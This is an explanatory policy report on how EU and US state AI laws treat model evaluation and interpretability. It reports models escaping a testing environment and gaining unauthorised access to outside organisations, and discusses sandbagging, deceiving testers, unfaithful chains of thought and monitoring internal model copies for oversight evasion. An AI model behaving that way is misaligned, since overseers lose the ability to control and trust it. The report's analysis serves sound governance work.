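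This presumption seems to extend to Article 17, though the sources differ. The European Commission's *standardisation request* describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for the system itself. Article 17 is an obligation on the provider and belongs to a different section of the Act. CMS nonetheless expected the standard to give a presumption for Article 17, and the Digital Omnibus supports that view, since it refers to a "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in both sections.

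Even so, EN 18286 does not settle whether a system is accurate or transparent enough. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that other standards on risk management, transparency and accuracy are meant to complement EN 18286. According to CMS, the draft standard on transparency and human oversight is prEN 18229, Part 1. If European standards ever specify how a provider should check an explanation, that draft would be a natural place for the rule.

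### Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself under Annex VI. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, its technical file against the requirements for the system, and its actual design process and monitoring against the file. The last check is valuable because it tests whether the provider did what it wrote down, but no outsider has to confirm the result before the sale.

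Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside assessment. Their providers can choose self-assessment if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications, which are rules the Commission sets as a substitute for those standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Applying EN 18286 alone would not qualify a provider for self-assessment, because it covers the quality management system rather than all the requirements for the product.

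AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may involve a notified body. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use one. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

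Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the provider's technical documentation, can request further evidence, and runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. This amounts to white-box access, but the notified body has no obligation to use it for interpretability research. A notified body will not normally assess a CV-screening system.

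### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person subject to a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover the systems in point 2 of the annex, such as safety components in water or electricity supply.

Article 86 imposes a duty of explainability. It requires the employer to explain an individual decision to the applicant, whereas Article 13 requires the provider to inform the employer about the system in general. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unsigned guide for deployers, notes that the provider does not answer applicants' requests and only supplies information that the employer can use. An employer might write that a program ranked the applications, that a recruiter read the top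 twenty, and that the applicant ranked 63rd mainly because the job required a forklift licence. That is a respectable answer if it is accurate. But if the licence had little to do with the ranking, the explanation is clear but wrong, and the applicant and the employer may never find out.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9 to 17 but not Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also suggests a later start, because it covers deployers as well as providers. An applicant rejected in December 2026 would have a weak case under Article 86 alone, though data-protection law may help her if no human took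 part in the decision.

Article 43 is also outside the postponed sections, but this matters less because the provider's duty to have the system undergo conformity assessment is in Article 16, which the Omnibus postponed.

### The file of a CV-screening company

Suppose a small company sells employers a program that gives each CV a score from 0 to 100 against a job advert. It has built the program on another developer's language model, which it reaches over the internet, and has had that model trained further on 50,000 past hiring decisions. It cannot see the weights. Its file might contain these entries, with invented figures:

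| Entry | What the company writes | Work the entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| General logic | A language model compares the CV with the advert and produces a score | Reading the design documents |
| Optimisation and relevant parameters | The system predicts whom past recruiters would have interviewed, using skills and experience | Reading the design documents |
| Foreseeable risks | The score may disadvantage women, older applicants or people with career breaks | Research on hiring and a discussion among staff |
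| Test for discrimination | Exchanging male and female first names on 2,000 CVs moves the average score by 0.4 points; the limit, set beforehand, was 1 point | Running the system and comparing outputs |
| Accuracy | The score agrees with a panel of recruiters in 84% of cases, with separate figures for each age group | Running the system and collecting human judgements |
| Explanation of outputs | The program highlights phrases relevant to the score | Building the feature |
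| Quality management | Procedures, job descriptions, training records and supplier reviews | Management work |
| Monitoring after sale | Staff review complaints and score distributions every quarter | Collecting data from employers |

The company could write five of the eight entries without testing the model. The two test entries require experiments on inputs and outputs, as does useful monitoring. None of the eight entries requires studying the model's internals, which the company has no access to.

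Suppose the model marks down applicants with a career break, but only when the advert mentions frequent travel. Perhaps recruiters in the training data did the same. The company's name test used adverts for office jobs, so the result of 0.4 points is accurate and the system has passed. Women take career breaks more often than men, and many will lose interviews because of a behaviour that appears nowhere in the file. The company had listed career breaks as a risk but had not tested them in combination with travel.

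Examining the model's internals might have helped if a tool had revealed that the model was combining the two facts. A broader test of outputs, adding and removing career breaks across many kinds of advert, could also have caught the problem. The file is therefore weak partly because the model was hard to interpret and partly because the company decided how thoroughly to look for problems. An authority could argue that the company had foreseen the risk and tested it too narrowly, but the authority would first have to think of the right combination of facts.

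The entry on highlighted phrases is easier to check. The company could delete each highlighted phrase from a few hundred CVs, run them again and see whether the scores change more than when it deletes other phrases of similar length. This takes an afternoon and requires no access to weights. The company could then report in the file whether the highlighted phrases affect the model's scores, instead of only describing the highlighting feature, but the Act does not require it to run the experiment.

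Article 25 also gives the company some leverage over its supplier. It requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and "technical access" the company needs to comply, and under the Digital Omnibus, breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. But the company can complete its file without access to activations, so it would struggle to argue that it needs such access to comply.

If the language model's developer also sells the screening program, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead of a national authority. The Omnibus allows the Office to order "access to, and explanations relating to" the system. The Office can also fine a firm for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. An official who doubted that the highlighted phrases affect the score could therefore ask the developer, which would risk a fine if its answer was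 misleading.

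## What does the EU require of the most capable general-purpose models?

The developer of the language model behind that CV-screening program also has duties. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, separately from the products that firms build on them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not require any provider to study a model's internals. A voluntary Code of Practice comes closer, since it includes activations and gradients in the access evaluators should have, but only "as appropriate".

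These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk systems, by contrast, have been postponed.

### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

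Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use. A provider can take nearly all of this from its engineering records. One entry covers "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The word "parameters" is ambiguous here, as it is in the annex on high-risk systems, but it is harder to read as "design factors" because Annex XI also uses "number of parameters", which can only refer to the weights. The qualifier "as applicable" lets a provider keep the entry short.

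Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
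- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

These providers must also add their evaluation methods and results to the Annex XI file. They have to run experiments to fill in those entries, but the experiments can all be limited to the model's inputs and outputs. Article 55 sets no minimum score or acceptable level of risk, so it is mainly a management-based rule.

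### The Code's sequence

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments. It applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission published it with the rest of the Code in July 2025.

The company first writes a frontier framework describing how it will assess and limit risks, when it will run extra tests during development, and who is responsible. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. OpenAI wrote its framework partly with the Code in mind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers sample wording and placeholders drawn mainly from the Code in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but warns that a framework based on them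 may not fully adhere to the Code.

The company then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others and write scenarios for each risk it finds. For cyberattacks, a scenario might involve a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

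The company then analyzes the risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate."

The Code then requires the company to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that the company itself has already set in its framework. For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber risk, one tier might be finding known flaws in old software, and a higher one might be breaking into a well-defended network without help. The company adds a safety margin and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risks again.

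By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a model report. In it, the company explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so an official can read some of what the model produced. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The company publishes only summaries of its framework and report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

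The company updates the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as an incident, a new capability or a better testing method. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions. It reviews the framework at least once a year and records any failure to follow it.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped performance indicators, which might have given officials more to measure, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The drafters warned that the final text would not bring the indicators back. Officials can therefore check fairly easily whether a company took each step, but they have no agreed measure of how well it did so.

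### Where internals come in

Several provisions in the Safety and Security chapter concern a model's activations or its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering. The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter, and "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" appears only in a list of possible sources of risk. In the table below, a "duty" is something a company commits to by signing the Code.

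| Provision | Subject | Force | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Methods of testing a model | Testing is a duty; each method named is an example | Interpretability is not among the examples |
| Appendix 3.2 | Reducing the risk that a model deceives its testers | Duty | The company chooses among state-of-the-art techniques |
| Appendix 3.4 | Activations, gradients and logits for evaluation teams | Duty where "appropriate" | The company takes security risks into account |
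| Appendix 3.5 | The same access for outside evaluators | Duty where "appropriate" | No outside evaluation if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators |
| Measure 3.5 | Chains of thought for outside evaluators after release | Duty | Only if available; no duty for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought after release | Example that the company must take into account | It may choose other methods |
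| Measure 5.1 | Making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent | Example of an "emerging" safeguard | It may choose other safeguards |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting that chains of thought have become harder to read | Example of relevant information | The duty covers only material changes in risk |

The methods named in Measure 3.2 include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a flaw, like those in *AuditBench*). A company could therefore use a planted-behaviour test to check its auditing methods, but the Code does not require one. It does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a company can do entirely through conversation with the model.

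The duty to reduce deception gives a company a stronger reason to examine a model's internals. A model might detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which the Code counts as deception and which is hard to rule out from the model's answers alone. The Code suggests fine-tuning as one remedy, and Kane and colleagues also used further training to expose the hidden behaviours in their small models. Because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, this is arguably the closest the Code comes to naming a white-box method, though the Code does not require anyone to explain what the weights do.

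Appendix 3.4 is the provision most open to dispute. Companies must give evaluation teams "adequate access", including, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Logits are a model's raw scores for each possible next word, so they are outputs rather than internals. Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a minimum and "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for dealing with the risk. Under these definitions, a company must provide activations whenever an evaluation needs them. But the company is the first to judge whether an evaluation needs them, and the list ends in "and/or", which gives the company more discretion.

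Suppose an outside evaluator suspects that a model is hiding its hacking skills and asks the company for the model's activations to train a probe. The company replies that the evaluator doesn't need them, because fine-tuning is enough to bring out those skills, and that sharing them would expose trade secrets. Either side could be right, but the model report must describe the access the evaluator received, so the AI Office at least has a basis for asking about it.

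A company can skip outside evaluation if its search for qualified evaluators fails, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model must score no higher on light benchmarks than one the company has already assessed, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. A model with a hidden behaviour could still qualify, because that behaviour would not be a known difference. The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the older model's characteristics, including its tendencies. The Code assumes that a company has this visibility into every model it developed itself, which is generous given how little anyone knows about what large models learn.

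After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including their chains of thought if available. This duty does not cover activations or gradients. Chains of thought can misrepresent what drove an answer. The Code partly addresses this by including, among its examples of safeguards, filtering out training data that might make a model write unfaithful reasoning.

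### How the state of the art could raise the duty

As under the high-risk rules, better interpretability tools could make the duty more demanding without any change to the text. Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. Because the standard goes beyond best practice, it could include a good method even if all the leading developers declined to adopt it. The rules for high-risk systems refer to the *generally acknowledged* state of the art, which sounds slower to change.

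This definition has a weakness, since a method can be at the forefront of research without working well, as was probably true of sparse autoencoders in 2024. But the Code also requires methods to be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", so a company has grounds to leave out interpretability tools while their results are mixed.

Suppose this changes in 2027. Several laboratories show that a tool that reads activations finds 90% of planted behaviours, compared with half for conversation, and that it also finds some real faults in commercial models. A signatory that tests only through conversation would have to address the result by its next annual framework review. It would have to update its model report sooner if the new method gave it reason to think its reasoning about risk no longer held. The AI Office could also ask why the company chose its present method, because the Code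 requires companies to keep a record of their reasons.

The company could still reply that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, or that its own method works as well. The Code's recitals accept less advanced methods where these can conclusively rule out a risk, and welcome alternatives that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

The company first decides whether a method has become state of the art, and no committee is responsible for announcing it. The AI Office can disagree when it checks compliance. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can advise the Office and alert it to systemic risks.

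Companies that have not signed the Code must work from the text of Article 55, which requires them to evaluate models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. These two conditions can conflict, because a method at the forefront of research is unlikely to have a standard protocol yet. A non-signatory could therefore argue for waiting until one exists. The Commission could answer that Article 55 separately requires the company to assess systemic risks and their sources, without mentioning standardised tools.

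### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model powerful enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply.

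Signing is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 bind everyone who sells a covered model in the EU. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. A company could presumably submit its own framework and explain how each part meets Article 55, but it would have to defend its whole method, while a signatory can start from one the Commission has already found adequate.

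According to the Code's own text, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. It also does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. If a signatory follows every step but does the work badly, the Commission can still find that it has broken Article 55.

### The Commission's powers and their first uses

The Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording probably covers weights and activations, though it does not name them. The rules for notified bodies do mention a model's parameters.

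The Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the ceiling is

maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × annual turnover)

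which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A company risks a fine for breaking Article 55, but also for refusing access to its model or giving misleading answers.

So far, the Commission is known to have used only the first of these powers. It sent formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the main topics: how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. If the Commission ever publishes the answers about evaluators, they could show how companies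 have interpreted "as appropriate".

Two incidents then drew its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

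*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. No model evaluation, order or fine under these powers had become public by 6 December 2026.

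The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which would complicate an investigation. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the two incidents, since both happened during tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports that view to some extent, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". The companies could reply that one article cannot extend the scope of the whole Act. The outcome could also depend on whether the models were already on the market, because the exclusion covers only what happens before that.

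The AI Office also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. A developer's claim to have found nothing wrong in a model's activations would be even harder to verify, because the Office would need access to those activations and staff who could repeat the analysis.

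## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

All three states require the largest AI developers to write a frontier framework, publish it and follow it. Developers must also publish a model report with each release, summarize for the state the risks from their own use of their models, and report serious incidents. None of the three laws mentions interpretability. Under these laws, a developer has to study its models' internals only if its framework commits it to doing so.

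Only California's law is in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the act's main article. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028.

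The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Long passages of the statutes match word for word (GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

### Which developers and which risks

The laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Fine-tuning and other later training by the developer count towards the total. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only a few models had exceeded this threshold at the time. DeepSeek's latest models had not, although US government tests suggested that they were far easier to hijack or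 trick into misbehaving than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Only large developers need a framework, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer of a frontier model must still publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The consequences of failing to do so are unclear, because the main penalty clause in each act names only large developers.

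Firms that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The company that built a CV-screening program on someone else's language model would therefore have no duties under these state laws, although it has many under the EU's high-risk rules.

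A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
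- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, which these laws cover only if it leads to one of the listed events. Thousands of small, separate frauds would probably not count, because the damage has to come from one incident.

### What a large developer must write and report

The framework has to cover ten matters:

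1. how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations it applies in response;
4. how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
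6. when it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

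The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Every frontier developer must publish a model report, which the laws call a transparency report, with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took under its framework. Because these are summaries, readers may never see a test question or a model's answer, whereas the EU's AI Office receives samples of both.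 Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format.

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This matters because a company's engineers can work with a model for months before the public sees it.

Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the bar for a "critical safety incident" is high. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even without harm, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

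The three laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and administration:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" the ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
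| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies |
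| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| General power to make rules | None in the act | Yes | None in the act |

New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register with the state and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. California and Illinois protect employees who work on serious incidents if they report dangers or violations, and require large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's amended RAISE Act does not include these provisions.

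### How the law turns a plan into a duty

The laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, but they do not specify tests that a model must pass or methods that the developer must use. They penalise a developer for departing from what it wrote, so breaking a commitment that was voluntary in 2025 can be grounds for a lawsuit in 2026.

Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework that, before every release, a team that did not train the model will search its activations for signs of deception, and the release committee will read the results. A rival writes only that it "may draw on a range of techniques, including interpretability, where they are useful." If both then release a model without studying its internals, the attorney general could sue the first developer, but the second has broken no promise, so the first developer's lawyers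 will probably recommend the rival's wording next time.

This is the disincentive that Coglianese and Lazer described, and the fines look small by their measure, which is the expected penalty. If the promised search would delay a launch at a cost of $5 million, a $1 million fine would not change the decision even if detection were certain. Once all three laws require developers to follow their frameworks, one broken promise could in principle lead to fines totaling $3 million the first time and $7 million after that. The acts do not explain how to count violations, so skipping a promised test on five models might be one violation or five. For companies of this size, publicity and private lawsuits may well be stronger deterrents than the fines.

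A developer can also withdraw a promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company can do this simply by publishing an updated policy. The company must justify the change, but the acts set no standard for a good justification. The acts also do not specify which version of its framework a developer must follow if it changes the framework, releases a model the next day and publishes the change three weeks later.

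A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and it wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. An attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also binding, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The company would reply that the compliance framework is the only one it published under the act. No court has decided between these readings.

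### What stops a developer from promising nothing

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 would let a company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant, but this is probably an exaggeration. A document without any protocols would hardly meet the act's definition of a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for publishing one that does not comply. But a company could address all ten matters and still set its danger threshold very high, run one short test and promise to "consider" the result. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how thoroughly to cover them. The annual review is similarly weak because the developer updates the framework only "as appropriate".

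The ban on false and misleading statements may be a stronger constraint. It covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The wording does not limit the ban to the framework and the model report, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate it. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

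Suppose a model report says, "We examined the model's internals and found no sign of deception." The statement is false if nobody looked. If the team used a tool that had missed most of the deceptive models in its own trials, the statement is literally true but arguably misleading, and the developer would struggle to call it reasonable. The rule against false or misleading statements is the closest the state laws come to a quality standard for interpretability, but it affects only developers who choose to make such claims. This gives developers another reason to write nothing about internals.

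Of the three states, New York is best equipped to deal with developers that leave information out of their disclosures. Under the RAISE Act, the state's new office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider extra "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, make every large developer state which studies of model internals it carried out before a release, even if there were none. It probably could not order the studies themselves, because the clause covers only disclosure. The requirement to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each matter may also help, since the rival's sentence about "a range of techniques" would be hard to defend as detailed. If developers publish one framework for all three states, which seems cheapest, readers in California will also benefit from New York's wording.

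California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but these concern which models and developers the act covers, not what a framework must contain.

### Where work on model internals could enter

None of the three acts contains the words "interpretability", "explainability" or "activations". Each act defines "model weight" but uses the term only in provisions on theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The acts therefore treat weights as something for developers to protect, and do not require developers to understand them.

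Several of the ten matters could nonetheless include such work. The most relevant is the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. For example, a developer might let hundreds of copies of a model write and run code around the clock while another model checks their output for problems. The developer could add a probe that reads the copies' activations and raises an alarm when they resemble those of a model hiding something. Its framework would then describe the probe, who responds to an alarm and how quickly. The developer would also satisfy the acts if it relied entirely on logs and the copies' written reasoning.

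A developer might also study a model's internals when assessing it against the thresholds, to find out whether a low score on a test of weapons knowledge is genuine. In the entry on third parties, the developer could promise to give outside evaluators white-box access. The acts do not require any particular kind of access, and the model report only has to summarise how far evaluators were involved.

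Industry practice might also eventually affect what developers must describe. If all the leading developers began running a particular interpretability test before release, every large developer would have to describe how it approaches incorporating that practice. It could say that it had considered the test and decided against it. Signatories of the EU's Code would be less free to decline the test, because they have promised state-of-the-art evaluations.

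A developer that includes an interpretability study in its framework has to carry out the study, summarise it in the model report as a step taken under the framework, and avoid misleading anyone about the result. If the developer discontinues the study, it has to publish and justify the change. All of these duties depend on the developer's decision to include the study.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

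The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier bill with broader rules. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the report, and SB 53 draws on its principles.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that because AI changes so fast, a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better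 laws.

The argument comes partly from the people who shaped the policy. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Cuéllar, who is in the Carnegie writing group, now works at Anthropic. But the basic approach has wider support. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

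The warning about locking in rules too early is convincing for interpretability, as the history of sparse autoencoders shows. The claim that the laws will produce useful evidence is weaker, because they mainly produce evidence about what developers choose to study. If no framework committed its developer to examining model internals, legislators could read every model report for five years without learning whether such examinations work.

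Critics focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits of some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

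California's act requires a large developer to follow its published framework and summarise its results, but nobody routinely checks whether it has done either. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act delivers only "disclosure of intentions", which somewhat understates these duties. Verification may improve, since Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026.

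The lack of a minimum standard has proved harder to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature originally passed it, because that version required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The March 2026 amendment dropped both requirements in favour of California's approach. None of the three acts now requires a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, unless the developer's own framework does. None lets an official block a release because the model is too dangerous.

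Other critics think the laws already require too much. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and be costly to produce. The right to redact addresses part of this concern, but redactions also make it harder for outsiders to compare developers' practices. If developers treat their interpretability methods as trade secrets, readers may learn little more than that a study took place.

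### Has federal law displaced any of them?

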